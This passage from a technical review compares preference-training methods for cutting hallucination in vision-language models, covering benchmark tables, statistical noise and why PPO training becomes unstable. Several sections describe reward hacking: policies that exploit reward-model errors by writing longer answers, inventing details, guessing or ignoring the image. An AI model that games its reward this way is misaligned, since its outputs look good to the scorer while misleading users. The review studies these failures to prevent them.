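| No further training | 7.1 | 50.0 | 65.0 | n/a | n/a |
| HALVA | 5.7 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 9.1 | −7.4 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.1 | 49.8 | 65.8 | 1.4 | −6.7 |
| OPA-DPO | 2.4 | 45.2 | 61.8 | −5.6 | −11.8 |
| OViP, one epoch | 4.0 | 51.1 | 66.7 | 9.6 | +0.9 |

OPA-DPO hallucinated the fewest objects and had the lowest index. It did well on MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench, but it lost so much coverage that its caption score fell below that of the untrained model. HALVA is harder to reconcile with the theory because neither response in its pairs comes from the policy, yet it came within half a point of OViP on the index. However, HALVA had about twice as much training data as OViP and lost more on the general tests.

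The loss function also made a large difference when the data stayed the same. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the model with several versions of the loss on one set of self-generated pairs, sampled just before training. The full OViP loss scored 4.3 on the index. Without the image term, which leaves ordinary DPO, the score was −2.3, so training on the model's own responses left the model worse overall than no training did. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table because this experiment uses different reference values for the index. Matching the images to the model's errors accounted for only part of the benefit, since random crops of the original photograph scored 9.8 and the generated images scored 10.9.

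After two epochs, OViP outscored GRPO on the index by 10.0 to 6.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 8.0 to 5.0 for the larger one. Both methods learned from self-generated responses, so the difference must come from the loss, the image pairs or the reference answers that OViP falls back on.

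## Comparing the methods on one base model

Most results come from groups that compared their own method with one or two others, often using different data for each. In July 2024, Amirloo and colleagues published a broader comparison. They trained the same model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, with DPO, two other offline losses (IPO and SLiC), PPO, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm called RLOO, online DPO, and an equal mixture of online and offline DPO. As far as they knew, this was the first such study of vision-language models, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the same range of methods. The base model is now old, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores.

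### The data and the methods

Two datasets supplied most of the labels. POVID has 17,000 pairs with prompts and images from LLaVA's supervised training data. Its rejected responses are copies of the chosen ones with errors inserted, so the responses in each pair are nearly identical. VLFeedback has 80,000 examples with prompts from nine datasets. Its responses come from 12 models, so paired responses can differ in length, style and content as well as accuracy. About 37 per cent of the responses came from GPT-4V and 35 per cent from LLaVA-1.5 models.

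DPO, IPO and SLiC all train on stored pairs. In their usual forms, they differ only in how they treat the gap $\rho$ between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho}),\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{SLiC}}=\max(0,\,1-\beta\rho),\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{IPO}}=(\beta\rho-1)^2$$

Widening the gap $\rho$ always lowers the DPO loss a little. The SLiC loss stops falling once $\beta\rho$ reaches 1, and the IPO loss rises beyond that point. Amirloo and colleagues tried $\beta$ between 0.8 and 1.0 for IPO, which sets its target gap at 1 to 1.25 nats. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the SLiC loss keeps falling until the gap reaches 10 nats.

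RLOO stands for REINFORCE leave-one-out, after REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. It samples $k$ responses to a prompt, computes the penalized reward $R_i$ of each, and compares it with the average of the others:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

The update raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to $A_i$, or lowers it if $A_i$ is negative. With four responses and rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, the advantages are 0.4, 0.13, 0.13 and −0.67. Leaving each response out of the average it is compared with keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

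RLOO has no value model and no clip on the probability ratio, so it relies mainly on the KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference policy. Amirloo and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt, rescaled the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and set the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 0.4. The penalty therefore cancels the reward of a response that scores one standard deviation above average if its log-ratio is 2.5 nats.

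In online DPO, the judge was LLaVA-1.6-34B, a larger model from the same family, which could see the image. (A weaker judge gave worse results.) Online DPO takes only prompts and images from a dataset and ignores the stored responses. The mixture uses both sources. With $y_w$ and $y_l$ for a stored pair and $\tilde{y}_w$ and $\tilde{y}_l$ for a sampled one, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mix}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\,\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\tilde{y}_w,\tilde{y}_l)\big]$$

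where $\alpha$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a coin flip for each example. The stored pairs can contain good answers that the policy would rarely produce, while the sampled pairs show what it currently gets wrong. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) combines the two sources in a similar way but needs no judge. Its online part uses about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and a program checks the policy's answers against the known ones.

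### What each method scored

In the table, MMHal-Bench-V is the version of MMHal-Bench whose judge receives the image. Recall is the percentage of labelled objects that a description mentions. All methods except the last used POVID's prompts and images.

| Training | Source of labels | MMHal-Bench-V (0–6) | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 2.75 | 86.4 | 80.9 | 68.1 |
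| DPO | POVID | 3.07 | 88.1 | 78.6 | 73.5 |
| IPO | POVID | 3.11 | 87.6 | 82.3 | 69.8 |
| SLiC | POVID | 3.15 | 88.3 | 82.0 | 74.3 |
| PPO | reward model trained on VLFeedback | 3.09 | 87.5 | 80.2 | 67.2 |
| RLOO | reward model trained on VLFeedback | 2.72 | 87.2 | 78.7 | 64.6 |
| Online DPO | LLaVA-1.6-34B | 2.94 | 86.5 | 82.6 | 68.5 |
| Mixture | POVID and LLaVA-1.6-34B | 3.10 | 88.0 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
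| DPO | VLFeedback | 2.99 | 81.8 | 90.6 | 66.7 |

PPO, the mixture and the three offline losses on POVID score within 0.08 of one another on MMHal-Bench-V. They differ more in recall. DPO, SLiC and the mixture made the model mention more of the objects in an image, while PPO and RLOO made it mention fewer. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that offline training makes a model say less, and the likely reason is that POVID's chosen responses are detailed reference answers.

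Online DPO barely changed POPE scores and improved MMHal-Bench-V scores less than offline DPO did, but it did better on LLaVA-Bench, which rates general quality. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that POVID's pairs are designed to target hallucination, whereas two samples from the policy may not differ in a way that teaches it much about hallucination. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of work on text models, notes more generally that online preference methods can only learn from what the model produces.

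The mixture roughly matched the better of the two DPO versions on every measure in the table. But when the MMHal-Bench judge could not see the image, offline DPO scored highest at 3.16, followed by the untrained model and then the mixture. The case for using the mixture to reduce hallucination therefore depends on the newer judge, which seems to be the better one.

### What the reward models learned

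Before running PPO and RLOO, Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models on different datasets and tested how often each preferred the chosen response in pairs it had not seen. RLHF-V here is an updated version of the human-corrected data, with 5,700 pairs. For reward models based on LLaVA-1.6-7B, the accuracy was:

| Reward model trained on | POVID pairs | RLHF-V pairs | VLFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
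| POVID | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| POVID and RLHF-V | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| VLFeedback | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

An accuracy of 0.34 is worse than guessing, so the POVID model must have learned something that is reliably wrong on RLHF-V. This is probably because the edited copy is the rejected response in POVID but the chosen one in RLHF-V. A reward model that learned to prefer unedited text would do well on POVID and badly on RLHF-V, even if it ignored the image. A reward model trained on RLHF-V, but based on LLaVA-1.5-7B, shows the opposite pattern, with 0.86 on RLHF-V and 0.12 on POVID.

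With the POVID reward model, the policy's responses collapsed under both PPO and RLOO, so neither run has scores. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the dataset's small size and near-identical pairs caused the collapse. Training was stable only with the VLFeedback reward model, but that model performs close to chance on RLHF-V (0.53). It can hardly tell a description from a human-corrected version of it, the distinction that matters most for hallucination.

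### Different labels on each side

Amirloo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did not reliably outperform the much simpler DPO, even with the better reward model. However, they compared PPO and RLOO, using a reward model trained on VLFeedback, with DPO trained on POVID, so the labels differed as well as the algorithms.

Training DPO directly on VLFeedback makes the labels match, and the result looks very different. PPO leads by 0.10 on MMHal-Bench-V and by 5.7 points on POPE, while DPO leads by 10.4 points on LLaVA-Bench. This comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm either, because PPO used POVID's prompts and images and DPO used VLFeedback's.

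Some of PPO's lead on POPE comes from the amount of data used to train DPO. When Amirloo and colleagues trained DPO on a random 5,000 VLFeedback pairs instead of all 80,000, its POPE score was 86.3, almost the same as before training, and PPO's lead shrank to 1.2 points. DPO's lead on LLaVA-Bench shrank to 2.9 points. DPO trained on the smaller set scored 3.00 on MMHal-Bench-V, so the other 75,000 pairs had improved general answers and reduced yes/no accuracy without visibly affecting hallucination in open questions.

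The PPO model scored more like DPO on POVID than DPO on VLFeedback. Both it and the POVID DPO model were trained on POVID's prompts, and both improved on POPE and MMHal-Bench-V but lost about 3 points on MM-Vet, which tests general ability. Amirloo and colleagues find this remarkable because the PPO policy never saw POVID's responses, and they take it as a sign that prompts and images shape the result. Recall did not follow this pattern, rising by more than 5 points with DPO on POVID and falling by about 1 with PPO. Nor did RLOO, which used the same prompts and reward data as PPO but left MMHal-Bench-V unchanged.

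A matched test would need one more run, in which the policy samples pairs of responses to POVID's prompts, the VLFeedback reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the ranked pairs. PPO and DPO would then share prompts, labels and starting model. Without that run, the study is good evidence that PPO was not worth the extra trouble with the data available in 2024, but weak evidence about which algorithm reduces hallucination more from the same labels.

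Tuning may also have favoured DPO. For the offline methods, online DPO and the mixture, the researchers searched over four learning rates, three learning rates for the connector, three training lengths, three batch sizes and several values of $\beta$. That makes 432 combinations for DPO, though they don't say how many they ran. For PPO and RLOO, they list one learning rate and one training length each. They tried different values of $\beta$ for these two methods, and found that runs with a higher reward did no better on the benchmarks than those with a lower reward and less KL divergence.

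### What 96 questions can resolve

MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, each worth up to six points, so PPO's lead of 0.02 over DPO on POVID comes to about two points in total. If the judge had given one of PPO's answers 1 point instead of 4, the lead would be gone.

By a rough calculation, the gap between two models' average scores has to reach about 0.36 points to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 95 per cent level. This assumes a standard deviation of about 1.8 points per answer on the 0 to 6 scale, which is a reasonable guess, and a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores on the same question. The standard error is then $1.8/\sqrt{96}\approx0.18$ for each model's average, and also 0.18 for the difference between two averages. DPO's improvement over the untrained model, 0.32, falls just short of the threshold. PPO's lead over RLOO, 0.37, barely passes, and Amirloo and colleagues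 write that neither algorithm was clearly better. The evidence that training on POVID helps is more convincing for the methods together than for any one of them, because DPO, IPO, SLiC and the mixture all improved by similar amounts.

This covers only the noise from having few questions. Training the same model twice with different random seeds also gives different scores, and the study reports the best run for each method with no repeats. If runs differed only by chance, the best of 20 would on average score almost two standard deviations above the mean, so a method with a wider search would look better even if it were no better.

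The study reports two sets of scores for the untrained model, which give a small check on the measurements. The same model scored 2.75 and 2.71 on MMHal-Bench-V, 2.95 and 3.06 on the original MMHal-Bench, and 80.9 and 79.0 on LLaVA-Bench. The 1.9-point gap on LLaVA-Bench, which has only 60 questions on 24 images, is larger than the 1.6 points that separate PPO from DPO on POVID.

POPE has at least 3,000 questions, so the standard error of a score near 87 per cent is about 0.6 points or less. The 4.6-point drop after DPO on all of VLFeedback is therefore real. DPO's 1.7-point gain on POVID is probably real too, but it may not mean that the model sees better. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026), most of the change on POPE after preference training came from how readily the models answered yes. For each of four preference-trained models, the paper shifted the untrained model's tendency to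 answer yes by a single constant, chosen to match the trained model's share of yes answers. The shifted model came within 0.8 points of the trained model's accuracy in every case and gave the same answer to between 94 and 99 per cent of the questions.

### Changing the data instead of the algorithm

Amirloo and colleagues also used DPO throughout and varied the preference pairs, with 5,000 pairs each time. In one version, they kept VLFeedback's chosen responses and replaced the rejected ones with copies of the chosen ones that GPT-4 had edited to include plausible errors.

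| 5,000 pairs from | MMHal-Bench-V | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 2.93 | 88.2 | 81.9 | 71.8 |
| VLFeedback | 3.00 | 86.3 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| VLFeedback, errors inserted by GPT-4 | 3.33 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 68.7 |
| RLHF-V | 3.35 | 84.4 | 72.1 | 64.7 |

The 0.42 spread on MMHal-Bench-V is about as wide as the spread between all the algorithms. RLHF-V gave the best score there, but the model lost almost 9 points on LLaVA-Bench and mentioned fewer objects, so some of the improvement probably came from saying less. Inserting errors into VLFeedback's answers improved both MMHal-Bench-V and LLaVA-Bench but lowered the MM-Vet score by 5 points.

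The source of the chosen responses mattered less. Chosen responses from GPT-4V gave 3.02 on MMHal-Bench-V and 86.8 on LLaVA-Bench, while those from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a weaker model than the one in training, gave 3.01 and 88.6. Both runs used prompts from LLaVA's supervised data and errors inserted by GPT-4. This result fits poorly with the study's own suggestion that VLFeedback helps because the policy learns from stronger models.

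The comparison of offline DPO, online DPO and the mixture came out differently on RLHF-V than on POVID:

| Training on RLHF-V | MMHal-Bench-V | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.26 | 83.9 | 70.6 | 64.3 |
| Online DPO | 3.27 | 85.4 | 79.7 | 68.1 |
| Mixture | 3.16 | 85.6 | 78.5 | 67.8 |

Here online DPO matched offline DPO on hallucination without its losses elsewhere, so the mixture brought no further benefit. Online DPO uses none of the stored responses, so its two runs differed only in prompts and images. It scored 2.94 with POVID's and 3.27 with RLHF-V's, a difference nearly as large as the gain from DPO on POVID. RLHF-V's prompts may have helped because they were new to the model, while POVID's came from its supervised training data. However, the researchers found no clear benefit from new prompts when they tested them with DPO.

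The study's cleanest test of timing uses bias-driven hallucination sampling, its own method of making rejected responses by hiding most of the image from the model. One run used rejected responses generated once before training, and another generated them from the policy as it changed. The chosen responses, prompts and loss were the same. MMHal-Bench-V was 2.71 with the stored responses and 2.99 with the fresh ones. POPE was level, and recall and LLaVA-Bench were each slightly lower with the fresh responses. The result favours online generation, but on 96 questions a gap of 0.28 could still be chance.

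### Later comparisons and the earlier work on text

None of the closest later studies is a fully matched comparison. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on one dataset, using DPO for one epoch and GRPO for two, but did not test PPO. The GRPO model invented more objects (4.8 per cent of those it mentioned, against 3.7 for DPO) but had higher coverage (51.2 against 48.9). Xiao and colleagues' GRPO run beat their plain DPO run by 1.3 points on POPE's hardest questions, but they used accuracy on POPE itself as the reward. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) found that GRPO beat supervised training by an average of 3.1 points across general vision benchmarks, with the largest gain on reading text and charts, but those benchmarks don't measure hallucination. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) uses the same reward models for GRPO and DPO, a control missing from the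 2024 study, but its models generate images instead of describing them.

Researchers had already compared the two approaches on text-only models. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO on dialogue and on writing code. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites it among work suggesting that online training often gives better results. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training using the IPO loss for both. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the online models won more head-to-head comparisons. The offline models were better at telling which of two responses was preferable but worse at writing good ones. Changing the loss or using larger models did not close the gap.

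These findings may not apply to hallucination in vision-language models. A reward model for text needs only the prompt and the response, while one for hallucination must also read the image, and the one used for PPO in the 2024 study could barely recognize corrected errors. The text studies also measured general quality, and a longer, more detailed description can score higher on quality while containing more false statements. Amirloo and colleagues' results fit this distinction between quality and hallucination. Online DPO beat offline DPO on LLaVA-Bench by 4 points on POVID and 9 on RLHF-V, but on MMHal-Bench-V it was behind on POVID and level on RLHF-V.

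## Why PPO on vision-language models becomes unstable

Developers of offline methods often cite PPO's instability as a reason to avoid it, but few of them have run PPO on a vision-language model. Pi and colleagues, for example, took the claim from work on machine translation. They also cite Sun and colleagues' work on LLaVA-RLHF as finding that reward hacking is worse with images. Sun and colleagues did find that their reward model missed hallucinations during PPO, but they trained only vision-language models, so their runs can't show that reward hacking is less of a problem in text-only models.

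Amirloo and colleagues report that responses collapsed under both PPO and RLOO when the reward model had been trained on POVID. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that training collapsed at around step 150 with Reinforce++, a relative of PPO without a value model. They were training a judge, a model that picks the better of two answers to a question about an image. A rule scored each choice as right or wrong, so their runs involved neither image descriptions nor a learned reward.

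The most careful tests come from text-only models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) changed PPO one part at a time while training a 7-billion-parameter Chinese-language assistant on 28,000 prompts. They stopped most runs once the training curves were clear enough to compare.

### Two kinds of failure

In Zheng and colleagues' run with plain PPO, the loss settled smoothly and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers better. The policy had learned to rely everywhere on patterns that the reward model overrated, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse. In *R1-Reward*, the loss can grow so large that training breaks. Monitoring the loss would reveal this second problem but not pattern collapse.

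Zheng and colleagues found three better warning signs: the KL divergence from the reference policy, the average length of the answers and their perplexity. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token. Liu and colleagues measured an average log-probability of −0.90 per token for LLaVA-1.5-7B's own samples, which is a perplexity of about 2.5. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two or three equally likely tokens each time. After a collapse, answers became longer and perplexity fell, because the policy assigned very high probability to a few stock patterns.

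### Scores for unfamiliar responses

A learned reward is less accurate for responses unlike its training pairs, and PPO produces many such responses. Each update makes the overrated ones more common in the next batch, so the errors don't cancel out.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to whether PPO will be stable. In Amirloo and colleagues' experiments, a reward model that chose the right response in 99 per cent of held-out POVID pairs still made the policies collapse. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, reward models reached nearly their final accuracy after 200 of 1,000 training steps, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it started from the 200-step version.

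Amirloo and colleagues also prompted LLaVA-1.6-7B, without any reward training, to judge the same kinds of pairs. It was right on 93 per cent of POVID pairs, 82 per cent of RLHF-V pairs and 79 per cent of VLFeedback pairs. The reward model that they built from the same base model and trained on VLFeedback scored 76, 53 and 82 per cent. Reward training improved accuracy only on VLFeedback, and the model lost most of its ability to recognize the human corrections in RLHF-V. Comparing two responses may be easier than scoring each one alone, but the 29-point gap on RLHF-V is large.

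The prompted judge was not much use for training either. Online DPO with the 7-billion-parameter judge lowered the MMHal-Bench-V score from 2.75 to 2.72, while the 34-billion-parameter judge raised it to 2.94. Telling apart two responses in a prepared dataset is evidently easier than ranking two samples from the same policy. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that VLFeedback led to stable training partly because its labels rank sampled responses, as a reward model must do during PPO.

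The reward model probably caused the collapse in these experiments. PPO used a value model and a batch size of 32, while RLOO used no value model and a batch size of 256. On the same prompts and images, both collapsed with the POVID reward model and trained stably with the VLFeedback reward model. A poor value model or a small batch may have made PPO's collapse worse, but neither can explain RLOO's collapse.

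Zheng and colleagues examined the answer pairs on which their reward models' scores differed most from human judgments. In the Chinese data, the models gave higher scores to longer answers that contained made-up facts. When asked who Zou Kai is, the correct answer describes him as an Olympic gymnast born in Sichuan in 1988. A longer answer with the wrong year and province received a much higher score. In the English data, the models gave low scores to answers that admitted a lack of information. When a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, the reward model scored an answer that called it a porridge above one that asked for more details.

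The case for online reinforcement learning depends on a reward that scores admitting ignorance above giving a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues' English reward model often scored the wrong answer higher, and PPO with such a reward would teach the policy to guess.

Anthropic's remedy for text models was to collect new human comparisons and update the reward model and the policy every week. Amirloo and colleagues suggest using more varied data, building the reward model on a stronger base model, or computing the reward by checking each statement in a response separately.

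### The cost of moving away from the reference policy

The KL penalty limits how much a policy can gain from a reward error. Suppose a policy writes a 150-token answer that has drifted from the reference policy by an average of 0.05 nats per token, a modest drift close to the 0.039 that Yang and colleagues measured after DPO alone. The total drift is 7.5 nats, so a KL coefficient of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.75. If the reward model overrates the answer by 1.0, the policy still gains 0.25, so training reinforces the answer. With a coefficient of 0.2, the penalty is 1.5 and the policy loses 0.5. The penalty cancels the error at a coefficient of about 0.13 (1.0 divided by 7.5).

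Short answers need a higher KL coefficient because the penalty adds up over tokens, while the reward is given once per answer. At the same drift per token, a 40-token answer accumulates only 2 nats, so exploiting the same reward error still raises the objective until the coefficient reaches 0.5. A single coefficient will therefore be too low for one-sentence answers or too high for long descriptions.

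The effect of a KL coefficient also depends on the scale of the rewards. LLaVA-RLHF used 0.1, but its bonus for a correct answer was 2 points, enough to offset the penalty for 20 nats of drift. Zheng and colleagues note that Anthropic used 0.001 for a text model and found that the penalty had no significant effect. At that value, a reward error of 1.0 would offset the penalty for 1,000 nats, so the penalty was probably too weak to matter.

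Amirloo and colleagues' runs with a higher coefficient earned less reward but did better on the benchmarks. We would expect this from the example if much of the extra reward in the runs with a lower coefficient came from the reward model's errors. But the runs with a higher coefficient may also have done better because they changed the model less. The untrained model scored higher than the PPO model on LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet, so a run that stayed closer to it would have lost less on those tests whatever the reward model was like.

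Zheng and colleagues tested the KL penalty against other ways of restraining the policy:

| Change to plain PPO | What happened |
|---|---|
| Divide rewards by their running standard deviation | almost no difference |
| Normalize rewards, then clip them | stable for a while, with signs of a later collapse |
| Normalize advantages, then clip them | similar to clipping rewards, but harder to tune |
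| Change the clip on the probability ratio | little difference |
| KL penalty, coefficient 0.05 | stable over longer training |
| Bonus for varied output (entropy bonus) | stable with the right settings, but a 10 per cent change in one threshold made training fail |
| Compute the probability ratio against the reference policy instead of the latest snapshot | unsteady late in training; with a KL penalty, steadier but with a worse final policy |

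PPO's best-known feature, the clip on the probability ratio, did not provide lasting stability here because it limits only the size of each step. With the KL penalty, answers improved noticeably while the divergence from the starting model stayed near zero. Lower penalty coefficients gave higher rewards but more drift, and training fluctuated early on at every setting.

Reward clipping limits how much an error can raise an answer's reward. The code first normalizes the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then cuts off anything beyond a limit. With a limit of 0.3, which Zheng and colleagues tried, an overrated answer can receive at most 0.3 more than an average one. Even at a coefficient of 0.1, the 150-token answer's penalty of 0.75 would outweigh that gain. But a good description and an excellent one may both receive 0.3, so the reward would no longer distinguish them.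 Zheng and colleagues recommend a loose limit combined with a KL penalty. They also advise against clipping rewards, advantages and value predictions all at once, because some combinations conflicted.

In the self-rewarded GRPO method from the section on online reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues reduce the weight of responses the policy is very sure of by multiplying the reward by $\sigma(5(\bar{\ell}-0.1))$, where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average negative log-probability per token. An ordinary response with an $\bar{\ell}$ of 0.9 keeps 98 per cent of its reward. With these example settings, even a response with an $\bar{\ell}$ of zero keeps 38 per cent, although they say that the factor falls close to zero for overconfident responses. This weighting slows a collapse into stock phrases but wouldn't prevent one if the reward for those phrases is high enough.

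### The value model's first predictions

A value model that is inaccurate early in training gives misleading advantages. Suppose it predicts 0.2 for every prompt, while a typical response scores 0.8 and one that mentions a banana not in the image scores 0.5. The response with the banana has an advantage of 0.3, so the update makes it more likely even though it is worse than a typical response. Subtracting the batch average from the advantages removes an error that is the same everywhere, but not one that differs between prompts or between positions in a response.

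Developers usually initialize the value model with a copy of the reward model, as Sun and colleagues did. Zheng and colleagues doubted that this is ideal, because a reward model has learned to score complete responses, while a value model must make a prediction at every token. They also tried starting from the SFT model with a new, random output layer. The two versions differed early in training but converged to similar results. Training the value model alone until its prediction error was near zero, before updating the policy, made the run more stable. They recommend this instead of the usual gradual learning-rate warm-up.

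The value model's influence also depends on $\lambda$, a setting in generalized advantage estimation. At 0, each token's advantage depends mainly on the difference between two successive value predictions, so the value model's errors directly affect the update. At 1, which LLaVA-RLHF used, the advantage comes from the actual rewards and the value model supplies only the baseline, but the estimates are noisier. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9 and found that 0 was numerically unstable.

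The policy's starting point mattered far more than the value model's. When Zheng and colleagues ran PPO on the pre-trained model without SFT, its command of language deteriorated badly. Vision-language models rarely have this problem because they normally start PPO from an SFT model. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning alone gave poor results for their judge, so they first ran SFT on 200,000 preference examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o.

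Zheng and colleagues' final recipe, PPO-max, combines normalized and clipped rewards, the KL penalty and a pre-trained value model with some smaller measures, including an added loss on pre-training text. It ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. On English prompts that tested helpfulness, people preferred its answers 44 per cent of the time and the SFT model's 30 per cent. However, PPO lowered the Chinese model's score on a multiple-choice exam, and the added loss recovered only part of the drop. Zheng and colleagues caution that they aimed for stable training, which doesn't guarantee a better model.

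### Answers that grow longer

If a reward model scores long answers too highly, the policy learns to write longer ones. Zheng and colleagues saw similar changes in length and perplexity early in training with every method they tried, and suspected a bias in the reward model.

The KL penalty does little to stop answers from growing longer. Suppose the reference policy would end a description at a certain point with a probability of 0.9, while the trained policy continues with a probability of 0.9. Continuing adds log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 nats, which is a penalty of 0.22 at a coefficient of 0.1. If the extra sentences are what the reference policy would have written had it continued, they add no further penalty. An extra reward of 0.5 for a longer answer therefore outweighs the KL penalty, and a direct penalty on length, like the one in LLaVA-RLHF, is a better remedy.

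Longer answers are mostly an annoyance in a text assistant, but in image description they also give the policy more chances to hallucinate. If an image shows a bowl of oranges on a table, the policy has little left to describe after mentioning those objects and is more likely to add details the image doesn't support.

Online training can lengthen or shorten answers, depending on the reward. Zhang and colleagues' judge wrote responses about 15 per cent shorter than the base model's, because its reward depended only on the verdict. Amirloo and colleagues' PPO model mentioned slightly fewer objects than the untrained model, and the GRPO models in Long and colleagues' comparison wrote much shorter captions.

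### Small batches and oversized updates

PPO's four models take up memory, which leaves less room for the responses in each batch. Random error in the estimated update shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so an update from 32 independent responses is about 2.8 times as noisy as one from 256. Amirloo and colleagues ran PPO on one GPU and list a single batch size, 32, so their study doesn't show whether a larger one would have helped. Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 responses at a time and updated the models on 32, using machines with eight GPUs of 80 gigabytes each. A developer can add up the gradients from several small batches before each update, which takes longer but needs no extra memory.

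Zhang and colleagues identified two ways in which a few unusual tokens or responses can dominate an update. First, PPO's clip does not apply when a token with a negative advantage has become more likely, so the ratio of its new probability to its old one has no upper limit. In their example, a token's log-probability rises from −10 to −0.1, which gives a ratio of about 20,000. With an advantage of −1, the token's loss is also about 20,000, compared with about 1 for a normal token. They attribute the problem to the recent habits of dropping the KL penalty and updating the policy several times on the same responses, both of which let the ratio grow.

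The other is advantage normalization. When a model is trained as a judge, most verdicts in a batch are soon correct. If 255 responses earn 1 and one earns 0, normalization gives the error an advantage of about −16 and each correct verdict 0.06. In a batch of 32 with one error, the error's advantage is only −5.6. But the error has almost three times as much influence on the smaller batch's average (5.6/32 ≈ 0.17) as on the larger one's (16/256 ≈ 0.06).

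StableReinforce makes three changes to Reinforce++. It limits the log of the probability ratio to between −6.9 and 6.9, which keeps the ratio between about 0.001 and 1,000. It sets normalized advantages above 3 or below −3 to zero. It also adds a consistency reward, based on another model's check of whether the judge's reasoning supports its verdict.

Both limits have drawbacks. A token outside the ratio limit has no gradient, so the token in the example would no longer affect the update, even to bring its own probability back down. A token with a ratio of 900 is inside the limit and still has 900 times the effect of a token whose probability hasn't changed.

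The advantage filter can also discard useful mistakes. With rewards of 0 and 1, and ignoring the KL terms, a wrong verdict has a normalized advantage of $-\sqrt{c/w}$, where $c$ and $w$ are the numbers of correct and wrong verdicts in the batch. When fewer than 10 per cent of verdicts are wrong, this value falls below −3, so the filter removes every mistake and the policy trains only on its successes. Zhang and colleagues trained on examples that GPT-4o had failed at least once, which probably kept enough mistakes in each batch for some to pass the filter.

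StableReinforce did not collapse, and its loss converged faster than that of Reinforce++. The comparison tests the three changes together, so it doesn't show which prevented the collapse. The resulting judge beat earlier multimodal reward models by 8.4 per cent on one benchmark and 14.3 per cent on another. Those gains come from the whole procedure, including the SFT stage, and don't measure stability.

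The two numerical problems would arise in the same way in a text-only model with the same probabilities and rewards. They may be rarer when the reward is a learned score for a description, because such scores vary more than a right-or-wrong verdict.

### A reward model that ignores the image

One cause specific to images is that a reward model can ignore the image and learn to tell chosen from rejected responses by their wording alone, as the POVID reward model probably did. In a text-only task, a reward model may overrate a false birthplace because it lacks the correct one, but a reward model scoring an image description can fail to use evidence that is in its input.

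The damage depends on the KL coefficient. Section 1 gave the form of the policy that maximizes the shared objective. If the reward depends only on the prompt $x$ and the response, and not on the image $m$, that formula gives, for any two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid m,x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid m,x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid m,x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

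Only the first term on the right depends on the image. Suppose that, for the photograph of the oranges, the reference policy is 20 times as likely to write an accurate description as one that invents a banana, a difference of 3 nats. The reward model scores the banana version 0.5 higher because it is longer. With a coefficient of 0.1, the reward adds 5 nats in favour of the banana version, and the best policy is about 7 times as likely to write it as the accurate one. With a coefficient of 0.4, the reward adds only 1.25 nats, and the accurate description is about 6 times as likely as the banana version. As the coefficient approaches zero, the policy gives the same answer for every photograph.

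Stable training doesn't mean that the reward model uses the image. Neither policy collapsed when trained with the VLFeedback reward model, but that reward model was close to chance on human corrections. Wang and colleagues found that DPO on VLFeedback pairs worked about as well without the images as with them, so those pairs may also be learnable from the text. The PPO model's small gain on MMHal-Bench-V would not be surprising if its reward model relied mostly on the text.

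Models trained offline can learn the same shortcut. Amirloo and colleagues made rejected responses easier to recognize, either by using a weaker model to insert the errors or by adding obvious tags, such as a sentence stating that the response was factually incorrect. DPO then gave worse results.

Sun and colleagues address the problem by giving their reward model captions that describe the image, because the model is more likely to use text than the image itself. This helps only with what the captions mention. Zhang and colleagues instead include the image in their self-computed reward by comparing each thing a response mentions with the most similar region of the image. But if the response invents a banana, the most similar region may be an orange, which looks enough like a banana to earn part of the score.

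Before running PPO, a developer can check whether the reward model uses the image by scoring the same description with the correct image and with a different one. If the scores barely change, the model is ignoring the image. Training it on pairs like those mDPO uses, which have the same text but different images, could correct this, because the model can't distinguish the two without using the image.

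## Starting the reward model from the policy's own weights
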